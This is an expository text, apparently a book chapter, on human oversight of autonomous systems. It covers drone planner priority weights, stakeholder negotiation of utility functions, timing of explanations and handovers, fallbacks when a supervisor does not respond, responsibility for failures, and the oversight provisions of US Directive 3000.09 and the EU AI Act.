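A supervisor who sees that the planner has the wrong priorities could correct each plan, or she could correct the priorities. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested the second approach with the auction planner and the four simulated vehicles from the earlier experiment on human–automation collaboration. The planner could pursue five goals: covering new ground, carrying out searches the supervisor requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Thirty people took part, ten with each version of the controls:

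- **Fixed:** the designers' original formula, which the supervisor could not change.
- **One priority:** the supervisor selected a single goal at a time.
- **Several priorities:** she could select any combination of goals.

A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would plan an attack only if someone had selected that goal. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with the same orders throughout and one with new orders every five minutes.

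The groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. People who could select several priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than the one-priority group, and were better than the fixed group at updating the status of unknown targets when new intelligence came in. With ten people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference in performance. Their better awareness is more encouraging than their higher confidence, which may be misplaced if their performance was no better.

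The one-priority group found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first. But its members changed the planner's goals an average of 28 times per mission, versus 12 in the several-priorities group, because they could pursue a mixture of goals only by switching between them. Three of them also destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other two groups did. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching made errors more likely. If all 30 people had been equally prone to this mistake, there would have been only about a 3 percent chance of all three offenders being in that group, but three cases are too few to establish the cause. Locking the attack goal during the ban would have prevented the planner from proposing those attacks, however often the supervisor switched goals.

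Performance is also hard to judge once people can choose the goals. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions. The best plans, measured by mission time and the value of the targets, came from the version in which people could not adjust the weights. Participants later explained that they had also been limiting the risk to the drones, which the experimenters did not score, so their plans may have been better by their own standards.

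### Settling weights among several people

The person at the controls is rarely the only one with a stake in the plan. If the corridor robot belongs to a hospital, its manager wants deliveries on time, a safety officer wants no collisions and the technicians want the battery to last. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, propose a method for turning such preferences into one set of weights:

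1. **Compare.** Each person compares the qualities two at a time, on a scale from 1 for "equally preferred" to 9 for "extremely preferred".
2. **Check each person's answers.** If someone prefers safety to speed and speed to energy, but energy to safety, the software asks for a revision.
3. **Check for agreement.** The software compares how the different people rank the qualities.
4. **Negotiate.** If the rankings differ too much, people exchange reasons and revise their answers. The final weights are an average, in which some people's answers may count more than others'.

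In their example, one person rates safety 7 against speed and 9 against energy, and rates speed and energy equal. With three qualities, the method multiplies each quality's three ratings (including a 1 for itself), takes the cube root, and divides it by the sum of all three roots. The cube roots are 3.98 for safety (from 1 × 7 × 9), 0.52 for speed (from 1/7) and 0.48 for energy (from 1/9), which give weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ratings are slightly inconsistent, because someone who rates speed and energy equal should prefer safety to both by the same amount, but the discrepancy is well within the method's tolerance.

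A safety weight of 0.8 means little until the scale for each quality is fixed. The 2021 paper applies the weights directly to the expected number of collisions and the duration. With time in minutes, the weighted total is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.24 for corridor A and 0.26 for corridor B, so the robot takes A, which has the lower total. With time in seconds, the totals are 12.04 for A and 6.16 for B, so the same weights send it through B. A later version of the method, in Wohlrab and Garlan (2022), *A negotiation support system for defining utility functions for multi-stakeholder self-adaptive systems*, first converts each quality into a utility score. That removes the problem with units, but someone still has to decide which values are good enough and which are unacceptable.

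The later version also includes software that explains conflicts and suggests changes that would bring people closer to agreement. It measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepts any score of 0.3 or higher, which is a lenient threshold. Suppose the safety officer and the technician both rank safety first, energy second and speed third, while the manager ranks speed first, safety second and energy third. Their agreement is 0.33, so the software would accept it even though two of the three people rank the manager's top priority last.

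Averaging also rewards exaggeration, a risk that Wohlrab and Garlan acknowledge. Suppose only safety and speed matter, the safety officer wants a weight of 0.8 on safety, and the manager wants 0.4. If both are honest, the average is 0.6. If the manager claims to want a weight of 0, the average falls to 0.4, which is what he actually wanted. Asking for reasons makes exaggerating harder, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

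Averaging cannot settle some conflicts. In the test of the software, the end user required a speed of at least 2 metres per second to meet deadlines, while the safety expert required at most 1 metre per second because tests had shown higher speeds to be unsafe. The software gave the decision to whoever had more authority over the disputed quality. Because the dispute was formally about speed, the end user could delete a safety limit without having any authority over safety. Some participants playing the end user did so, and one spoke of accepting a little risk. Others deferred to the expert, and most began by negotiating. A safer rule would assign authority according to the reason for a limit rather than the quantity it restricts.

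The 14 participants all worked in academia and played roles written for them, while one of the researchers played the other side. They liked seeing everyone's preferences and reasons, but several doubted that they could use the tool without help. The study can't show how people bargain when their own deadlines or safety are at stake. The method also gives no say to anyone who isn't invited to take part, such as a visitor the robot might run into.

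### Weights, limits and strict priorities

A weighted sum lets enough of one quality make up for a shortage of another, which is both its main advantage and its main danger. Suppose a search drone's planner counts each percentage point of battery as worth 0.1 minutes. If one route saves 4 minutes but uses 30 more points, the planner chooses it because the extra battery use counts as only 3 minutes. That makes sense if the battery is at 80 percent. At 25 percent, the planner would still choose that route, and the drone would run out of power and crash.

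A hard limit, such as "always land with at least 15 percent", prevents this. Wohlrab and Garlan use such limits for requirements that must hold whatever else the system could gain, and they ask people to record the reason for each one. But a limit can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the drone finds a swimmer when it has just enough charge to get home within the limit, and the rescue boat needs two more minutes of guidance. The drone must then fly home, which protects a 20,000-dollar machine but could lead to the swimmer's death. The commander would know that she could waive the limit if the recorded reason were "so that we don't lose the drone", but that she should be much more careful if it were "so that the drone doesn't fall on the crowd at the bridge". A limit can also be so strict that no plan meets it. For example, a robot that may accept at most a 0.04 chance of a collision can't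 use any of the four corridors.

Many organisations say that safety comes first. As a strict priority order, this means that the planner picks the safest plan and considers speed only to break ties. If there were a corridor E that took 20 minutes and had a 0.049 chance of a collision, the robot would choose it over A, spending 18 extra minutes to lower the chance by 0.001. At that rate, avoiding one collision takes 18,000 extra minutes, or twelve and a half days. The estimates are probably not accurate to a thousandth either, so E might not be safer than A. People who say "safety first" usually mean that a plan must meet a safety limit, and that safety can be traded against speed once it does.

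A sensible default for risky decisions is to set limits on harms that nobody may trade away, then use weights to choose among the remaining plans. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, airspace rules and safety requirements are fixed, but people can reasonably disagree about how to balance better data against disturbed wildlife, neighbours' privacy and battery use. People can also disagree about which concerns should be fixed, since a neighbour may regard her privacy as a right while the drone's operator sees it as one of several goals to balance.

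### Revising preferences during operation

Even weights that everyone accepts can become outdated. Autili and colleagues point out that how much disturbance to wildlife is acceptable may depend on the season or place. They argue that designers should specify how a system collects, updates and reconciles preferences while it runs, instead of fixing them all beforehand. Their paper proposes a research programme and does not test a system, but other researchers have built some of the parts.

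*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people change a robot's priorities by talking to it. A model that interprets images describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting and whether people are present. If someone asks the robot to keep its distance, a language model turns the request into a written rule for similar situations. Another language model converts the rules that apply into weights for goals such as efficiency, speed and distance from people. The robot's movement software has learned to drive under many weights, so the robot can change its behaviour without retraining.

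People can read and edit the rules, which makes a misunderstanding easier to find than in a list of weights. But a model still estimates the weights, so an explanation of the kind Sukkerd tested would help the supervisor see how much time a rule adds. The requirements to reach the goal and avoid collisions are fixed, and the language model is instructed not to store rules that conflict with them. However, the robot learned to avoid collisions through training, which makes them less likely but still possible. A hard limit would need a separate mechanism, such as a sensor that cuts power to the motors.

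The same technique can control physical force. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a robot controller that takes as an input the balance between following commands and yielding when something pushes against the robot, and a user can change this balance during operation. A robot that helps someone stand up has to apply some force, so a preference that would be harmless in a navigation app could cause an injury. It makes sense to fix a maximum force and let users adjust the balance freely only below it.

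Software can also infer weights from people's choices, so they don't have to state them. If the supervisor prefers corridor B to corridor A, avoiding a collision is worth less than 6.7 minutes to her. If she then chooses the safer of two routes that have the same risks as A and B but differ by only half a minute, avoiding a collision is worth more than 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3 minutes. Real choices are less consistent, so one common approach keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it after every answer. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) combines this approach with a direct search for behaviours the user will rank highly, and examines how users perceive the robot's learning.

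When users disagree, a single set of learned weights can hide the disagreement. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method that keeps each user's reasons. In one example, a caregiver and her patient give arguments about whether a robot should repeat a test. Each argument starts with the same strength and supports or attacks others, and the robot picks the option that ends up stronger. Either person can add or revise arguments later, and the robot's own observations can change how much an argument counts. Users can then dispute a particular reason, such as whether the patient understood the instructions the first time, which is easier than arguing over whether a weight should be 0.6 or 0.7.

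All of these methods rely on people expressing a preference, which a supervisor on the loop seldom does. If the software counts each plan she lets through as evidence that she likes the trade-off, most of its evidence will come from plans she never looked at. If a robot took corridor A a hundred times while she was on the radio, the software would estimate that she puts a high value on avoiding collisions. It would be safer to learn only from choices in which she saw both corridors and picked one.

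## When the machine should explain itself or hand over

A robot learns more about its supervisor's priorities if it shows her both corridors before she chooses between them, but she has to stop what she is doing to look. Any explanation interrupts her in the same way. It may help her stop a bad plan or leave a good one alone, but it may also arrive while she is busy or use up the time she needs to act. Software can weigh these effects before explaining a plan, and make a similar comparison before handing her the controls.

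### When an explanation is worth the delay

*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation by its content, effect and cost. If a search drone plans to fly under a bridge, the content could be "shortest route, 2 metres of clearance". The effect is how much this helps the commander judge the plan. The cost includes the delay and the chance that she misjudges the plan. The system should explain only if doing so improves its overall utility.

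In an example with invented numbers, 10 percent of plans are harmful, each harmful plan that goes ahead causes a loss of 100, and each veto of a good plan causes a loss of 20.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans she vetoes | 60% | 85% |
| Good plans she vetoes | 20% | 10% |
| Loss from harmful plans | 0.1 × 0.40 × 100 = 4.0 | 0.1 × 0.15 × 100 = 1.5 |
| Loss from wrong vetoes | 0.9 × 0.20 × 20 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.8 |
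| Expected loss per plan | 7.6 | 3.3, plus the cost of delay |

The explanation reduces losses by 4.3, so it is worth giving if the delay adds less than that. Of the reduction, 1.8 comes from good plans that she no longer stops, so explanations can be useful even when the machine is rarely wrong. If only 1 percent of plans were harmful, the explanation would still reduce losses by 2.2, nearly all of it by preventing wrong vetoes.

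These figures assume that she reads the explanation. If there is only a 40 percent chance that she is free to look at the screen, and she can't veto anything otherwise, the saving falls to 0.4 × 4.3, or about 1.7. The drone may also keep flying while she reads, in which case the explanation uses up part of the intervention window. Suppose all her vetoes would arrive in time without an explanation. Adding one then helps only if at least 36 percent of her vetoes still arrive in time.

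A persuasive explanation can lower the expected loss while letting more harmful plans through. Suppose it makes her veto only 50 percent of harmful plans and 5 percent of good ones. The expected loss falls from 7.6 to 5.9 because she interrupts far fewer good plans, even though she also stops fewer harmful ones. If each harmful plan that went ahead caused a loss of 300 instead of 100, the expected loss would be 15.9 with the explanation and 15.6 without it, even before counting the delay. A designer who measures only how often people accept the machine's plans would miss this.

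### How a model checker makes the choice

The table covers a single moment, but a commander who is on the radio now may be free in a minute. Probabilistic model checking can account for such changes. A designer describes the machine, its surroundings and the supervisor as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. A program called a model checker then calculates how likely an outcome is, or which choices give the best average result. It covers every possible path through the model, whereas an ordinary simulation covers only a sample. Li, Adepu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM.

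Suppose an explanation costs 1.5 in delay, and a commander who is on the radio has a 50 percent chance of being free after each minute. The calculation works backwards from the state in which she is free:

1. **She is free.** Explaining costs 3.3 + 1.5 = 4.8, which is better than 7.6, so the drone should explain.
2. **She is on the radio and the drone goes ahead.** Nobody can veto the plan, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10.
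3. **She is on the radio and the drone waits.** It waits two minutes on average. If each minute costs 1, the expected loss is 2 + 4.8 = 6.8.

The drone should therefore wait and then explain. If each minute of waiting added a penalty of 3, the total would be 10.8, and the drone should go ahead at once. A person can do this sum on paper, but a model with four drones, their batteries and the weather can have many thousands of states.

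The answer is exact only for the model. If the explanation really raised the share of harmful plans she vetoes from 60 to just 65 percent, and left wrong vetoes at 20 percent, it would prevent a loss of 0.5 but add a loss of 1.5. The model checker would still recommend the explanation, because it would calculate with the 85 percent that somebody entered by mistake.

In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to operators who carry out part of the response themselves, and judge an explanation by how it affects the operator's ability to do so. Their scenario is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests meant to make a site unusable. Such a flood can look much like a crowd of readers after a major event, so it may help an operator to know what the software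 has detected before she starts blocking visitors.

Both papers offer a method of calculation, and the conference programme lists the human-on-the-loop paper under new ideas and emerging results. They make a good case that explaining everything is a poor default, but they provide no evidence that real supervisors respond to explanations as they do in the models.

### A model of the supervisor

The numbers for the supervisor have to come from somewhere. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, build them from three parts:

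- **Opportunity:** whether she can do the task now, for example because she is on site and not busy.
- **Willingness:** passing conditions that affect whether she will do it, such as stress or fatigue.
- **Capability:** lasting attributes that affect whether she will succeed, such as training.

The case study is software that collects readings from sensors at wind and solar power plants. When new sensors exceed its capacity, the system can activate another processing computer automatically or prompt an operator to install one. Automatic activation adds capacity for 80 requests per second. The operator can add 150 because she can also redistribute the existing sensors, but she takes longer and may fail.

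If the operator is available, her chance of success is her willingness times her capability. Willingness falls in a straight line from 1 at no stress to 0 at a stress level of 10. Capability depends on training, which is scored from 0 to 1. It equals the training score when that score is between 0.4 and 0.8, is 1 above that range, and is a third of the training score below it. An operator with a training score of 0.6 and a stress level of 3 has a capability of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.7, so her chance of success is 42 percent.

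Under the plan that involves her, the software sends her a text message and waits 50 seconds. If some sensors still have no computer, it activates one itself. Cámara and colleagues used a model checker that treats the situation as a game in which the system acts to raise its score and the environment acts to lower it. In this study, the environment only kept track of time. Performance made up 80 percent of the score and running costs 20 percent.

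The automatic plan scored 112.75 regardless of the operator's stress or training. Asking the operator scored more than 140 at best and averaged 114.66 across all combinations of stress and training. Choosing the better plan for each combination raised the average to 118.17, and asking the operator was the better plan in 45 percent of combinations. The paper reports an improvement of nearly 8 percent, but that figure compares the better plan with the worse one in each combination. The gain is 4.8 percent over always using the automatic plan and 3.1 percent over always asking the operator.

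The published averages also show roughly how many points are lost when the software misjudges the operator. They imply a score of about 107 when she fails and the software steps in late, and just over 140 when she succeeds. Asking an operator with a 42 percent chance of success therefore scores about 121. If the software wrongly estimates her stress level at 9, it uses the automatic plan and loses about 8 points. If her stress level is 9 but the software estimates it at 3, it asks her and loses about 4. Asking unnecessarily loses fewer points here because the software takes over after 50 seconds. Without that fallback, it could easily lose more points than wrongly using the automatic plan.

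Small errors matter most near the jumps in the capability formula. An unstressed operator with training of 0.39 has a 13 percent chance of success, but at 0.41 her chance is 41 percent and the software switches to asking her. A real person's ability would not triple over such a small difference in training. Cámara and colleagues chose the formulas to illustrate the method and planned to run experiments with people later. Their results show that the best plan can depend on the operator's condition, but they don't show how stress affects a real operator.

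Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning*, model people in more detail. In their example, a hospital robot escorts a patient to a waiting room, follows a doctor to fetch equipment, and then takes the patient to the examination. The simulated patient tires while walking and recovers while standing. The probability that she ignores the robot's suggestions depends on whether her profile is "focused", "nominal" or "inattentive". These three profiles, three states of health and two age groups give 18 types of patient. The doctor's position, the robot's speed and its battery charge also vary.

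Checking every case would take too long, so Bersani and colleagues use statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many simulated runs. If 900 of 1,000 runs succeed, the estimate is 90 percent, give or take about 2 points. Because even this can be too slow while the robot is working, they run the simulations beforehand and train a classifier on the results. The classifier predicts success or failure orders of magnitude faster. Another program shows which factors drove the prediction, so that a person can see whether to charge the robot or slow it down.

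The classifier adds its own errors to those of the model, and it can become outdated when conditions change. Benecchi and colleagues (2026) address the second problem with a background process that keeps improving the predictor as conditions change. In their tests, this reduced the error in the system's decisions and helped the system meet its dependability goals more often. *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* (2026) describes a system that uses such predictions to change the machine's behaviour before a mission goes wrong. However, even a classifier that matches the simulation perfectly will be wrong if the simulation's assumptions about people are wrong, for example if real patients ignore the robot twice as often as simulated ones do.

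### Timing explanations for real people

Experiments with people can test some of these assumptions. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) studies drones that advise a person on where to search. The drones explain their advice when it is likely to surprise the person, because frequent explanations annoy people and lead them to stop paying attention.

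The software estimates her surprise in two ways. It compares the reward she probably expects with the reward it predicts for her, and it compares the path she probably has in mind with the one it recommends. Differences between the paths count more the closer they are to her. If the weight halves with each square of distance, three differing squares at distances 1, 2 and 3 add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, while three at distances 5, 6 and 7 add up to 0.055. The software weights and combines the two measures, and gives an explanation if the result exceeds a set penalty for interrupting her.

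Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched videos of a treasure hunt played three times, with explanations timed differently in each. Luebbers and colleagues regard the students' feedback as validation of the rule, but it is weak evidence because people watching a video don't have to interrupt their own work to read an explanation. The rule also leaves a gap in supervision, because if the drones keep giving the same bad advice, the advice stops being surprising and no longer triggers an explanation.

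In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated automated car. People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand, but their anxiety and workload did not differ. This favours early explanations if the aim is acceptance. However, the study measured trust and preference, so it can't show whether an early explanation helps people catch a wrong action, though it at least leaves them more time for a veto.

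The content of the message can change what people do as well as how they feel. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested 64 drivers in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing, such as "car is braking", some heard why, such as "obstacle ahead", and some heard both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Those who heard both drove most safely, but the combination also caused more negative feelings. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, so a designer who relied on their preference would have chosen a less safe message.

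If the success rates from Sukkerd and colleagues' study of trade-off explanations replace the invented ones in the worked example, explanations cut the expected loss from 11.4 to 4.5. They would therefore be worth giving as long as the delay they cause adds no more than 6.9 to the expected loss. The benefit would probably be smaller for a working supervisor, because the study's participants had an easier task and no other job to do.

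### When to hand over

Handing over control demands more of a supervisor than an explanation does, because she has to act on what she learns. The simplest way to decide when to hand over is to use a fixed trigger. A drone might prompt its supervisor to take manual control whenever the wind exceeds 12 metres per second. Similarly, a coding agent in Anthropic's auto mode goes back to prompting for approval after three blocked actions in a row. People can learn a fixed trigger and engineers can test it, but a trigger based on wind speed doesn't account for whether the supervisor is ready to fly.

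With adaptive autonomy, the machine changes how much it does by itself according to the situation and the state of the supervisor. Cámara, Garlan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, treat the choice between manual and automated repairs in this way. For the drone, suppose a descent in strong wind fails 20 percent of the time under automatic control. A commander who is ready fails 5 percent of the time, and one who has just looked up from something else fails 50 percent of the time. If *r* is the chance that she is ready, handing over is better when

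0.05*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) < 0.2,

which means that *r* must be above two thirds. At *r* = 0.5, a handover would raise the chance of failure from 20 to 27.5 percent, even though she is the better pilot when ready.

Warning the person beforehand can change whether the machine should hand over. If the warning raises *r* to 0.9, the chance of failure after a handover falls to 9.5 percent. In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) model such warnings by how much they help a person understand the context of the task. They use the model to decide when to send a warning and in what form, with people and robots delivering goods together as their example. A warning that comes too late leaves no time to prepare, as with drivers who touch the controls before they understand the traffic. If it comes much too early, the person may go back to listening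 to the radio and forget it.

Adaptive autonomy is harder to follow than a fixed trigger. If the estimate of *r* drifts between 0.65 and 0.70, a drone with a single threshold could offer and withdraw control every few seconds. Engineers can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for handing over control and taking it back, and a minimum time between changes. The supervisor also needs to see each change as it happens, or the machine will cause mode confusion, which puts its supervisors at risk.

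### A control cycle that includes the supervisor

The usual monitor-analyse-plan-execute cycle does not include the supervisor's state. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds it, with examples from DroneResponse. The paper draws on research that lists eight requirements for human-machine teamwork, including predictable plans, alerts for critical problems, calibrated trust and a way to redirect the machine. The table gives the main additions to each step.

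| Step | What the extension adds |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Data on the person's goals, instructions, workload and response times |
| Analyse | Live views and a history of past decisions, so that the person can analyse the situation too |
| Plan | A way for the person to alter the plan or take over, and changes to alerts if she responds slowly |
| Execute | Requests for help when the drone's confidence is low, and actions by the person alongside the drone |

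Cleland-Huang and colleagues see this kind of teamwork as going beyond human-on-the-loop supervision, because each side can ask the other for help. But if the test is whether the machine goes ahead when the human says nothing, the commander is still on the loop whenever the drone acts without waiting for her. The extension changes the information the drone has about her, and so how well it can choose between acting and asking.

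*Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) adds a model of the person's mental workload, which the drones use in deciding whether to act alone, and a model for handling disagreements. The paper also points out that people often act on stale data, because transmission, display and thinking all take time. A drone flying at 5 metres per second is already 15 metres further on when the commander responds to a picture that is three seconds old. A drone should therefore slow down or hover before it hands over control, if it safely can.

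The researchers have run several of these models in a realistic simulator or in real flights with several people and drones. These runs show that the models can be turned into working software. Finding out whether the software improves supervision would require comparing it with an ordinary display and counting the errors people catch with each. Workload is also hard to infer from behaviour. A commander who takes ten seconds to answer may be overloaded, away from her desk or studying the picture carefully. If the software responds by sending fewer alerts, it helps her if she is overloaded, makes no difference if she is away and may deprive her of information if she is studying the picture.

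### Taking control back

In an emergency, DroneResponse lets people take over a drone with a hand-held radio controller. A takeover works only if the machine stops carrying out its own plan. Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019. A system called MCAS wrongly registered the aircraft's nose as too high and pushed it down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Its designers had not equipped it to detect this "tug-of-war", and it kept overpowering the pilots.

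A machine could treat repeated overrides as evidence that it is wrong. For example, if a commander reverses the same manoeuvre twice within ten seconds, the drone could stop repeating it and display the sensor reading that prompted it. But the person shouldn't always prevail. US Air Force F-16s have a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. A conscious pilot can override it, and it returns control after the recovery. Those limits make it much easier to justify than a system that can keep overriding an alert pilot.

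After taking over, a person also has to hand control back to the machine. Suppose the commander steers a drone across the river to look at a coat, then lets go of the controls. If the drone resumes its old plan, it may fly straight back to its last waypoint through the trees she avoided. It should plan a new route from its current position, show it to her and wait for her to confirm that she is finished, unless waiting there is dangerous.

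### If nobody answers

In on-the-loop supervision, the machine goes ahead with an ordinary action unless the supervisor objects. A request to take over needs the opposite rule, because otherwise nobody would be in control if she didn't respond. The machine should keep control until she explicitly accepts it, and it needs a plan in case she never does. In the power-plant study, for example, the system makes an automatic repair if nobody responds within 50 seconds. This repair is worse than a good manual one, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading a text message.

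Designers often make stopping the fallback. It suits a warehouse robot on an empty floor, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane or on a railway crossing creates a new hazard. Drones have several fallbacks, and any of them can be the wrong choice.

| If nobody answers | Reasonable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The air is calm and the battery is well charged | The battery is low or wind is pushing the drone toward trees |
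| Fly home | The route is clear | A rescue helicopter is crossing the route, or no other drone can see the swimmer |
| Land | There is open ground below | There is water or a crowd below |
| Carry on | The action is reversible and delay is harmful | The doubtful action is itself hard to reverse |

To choose the right fallback, the machine must also recognise its situation. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Leaving the traffic lane is often safer after a crash, but in this case the taxi should have stayed where it was.

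The deadline for an answer has to leave enough time for the fallback to work. Suppose a hovering drone has 40 percent of its battery left and uses 3 percentage points a minute. It needs 15 points to fly home and must land with 15 in reserve, so it can wait (40 − 30)/3, or a little over three minutes, before it must leave. If a headwind means it needs 22 points to fly home, it can wait only one minute, and a fixed three-minute limit would send it home too late. The drone has to run this calculation on board, because the commander's silence may be due to a failed radio link.

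Stopping can be just as harmful in software. An AI agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave two incomplete databases, with new orders arriving in both. Finishing the move could be safer than stopping, and undoing it could be safer still if the agent saved a copy first. For a task like this, the agent should ask any questions before it moves the first record, while it can still wait safely.

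## Responsibility, rules and evidence that supervision works

When a fallback fails, people look for someone who should have responded. Suppose a drone sends its commander a request for help, gets no reply for three minutes and flies home, and the swimmer it was watching drowns. The commander may have been careless, or she may have been busy saving another drone while a map covered the alert. The records would show no reply in either case, but it would be fair to blame her only if she had been careless.

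### When a supervisor is responsible

Aristotle excused people who acted from ignorance or under compulsion. Applied to a supervisor, those two excuses give four conditions for responsibility, and lacking any one of them can excuse her.

| Condition | If she approves actions | If she has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge:** she knows, or could reasonably find out, that the action may be harmful | She has a request to read, but may have no way to check it | She must also notice that there is something to check |
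| **Time:** she can judge and act before it is too late | The machine waits, though a backlog or an emergency may rush her | Everything has to fit into the intervention window |
| **Authority:** she may stop the action without fear of punishment | Her employer must accept refusals that cause delay | Her employer must accept interruptions that turn out to be needless |
| **Means:** she has a way to stop it that works | Refusing is enough | She needs a control within reach and a machine that obeys it |

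Requiring a person's approval makes it easier to hold someone responsible, because the machine waits for the person's decision and the person can stop it by refusing. But it doesn't guarantee that the person has the necessary knowledge or authority. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship had plenty of authority but did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

When a person supervises by veto, all four conditions can fail without anyone noticing. The commander had knowledge, authority and a button, but she needed eight seconds and had only five before the aircraft reached the branches. Blaming her for the crash would be a mistake, even if her job description made her responsible for every flight.

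A supervisor can also be responsible for the ignorance that would otherwise excuse her. If she muted the alerts to listen to music, she is responsible for not knowing about the danger. If her employer told her to mute them because they annoyed the rest of the crew, much of that responsibility is the employer's.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can land on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed, when it showed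 only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

The prosecution after the Tempe crash looks like another case. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

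The Uber operator does not fit Elish's description perfectly. She had the authority, the means and probably the time to brake, and she missed the danger only because she was looking down. But the car did not alert her when it recognised the emergency, and Uber had done little to keep its operators attentive. She was at fault, but the criminal law treated her as if she were the only one. Her conviction was no reason to hold the company less responsible, although it may have led people to do so.

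Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven look beyond the person at the controls in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

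The search drone that has to stay ten metres from everyone, including the drowning boy, fails the tracking condition because it follows its rule without accounting for the reason behind it. The car in Tempe also failed the condition, because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

On this account, a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. An automatic brake that reliably stops for pedestrians could meet both conditions even if nobody can override it in time, as long as the engineers who built it understand it and are accountable for it. A drone with a perfect stop button could still fail both. This seems right, but the conditions are hard to measure, and a company could satisfy the wording of the tracing condition by naming a responsible manager who has read the manual but has no power to change the product.

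### What US policy requires of weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself. The directive has a separate class for supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition therefore requires an intervention window before that damage occurs.

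Every weapon under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not control it manually.

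A veto alone would therefore not satisfy the directive, which also requires realistic testing, training, and an interface that trained operators readily understand. The directive does not require a veto, either. A weapon without one can go ahead if senior officials approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. Supervised weapons are exempt from that senior review if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects in fast or massed attacks. There is a practical case for the exemption, but it means that a veto helps a weapon qualify for the easier procedure in situations where operators have the least time to use the veto.

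The 2023 text was still US policy in the spring of 2026. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the fiscal 2026 defence act now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

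### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
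- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

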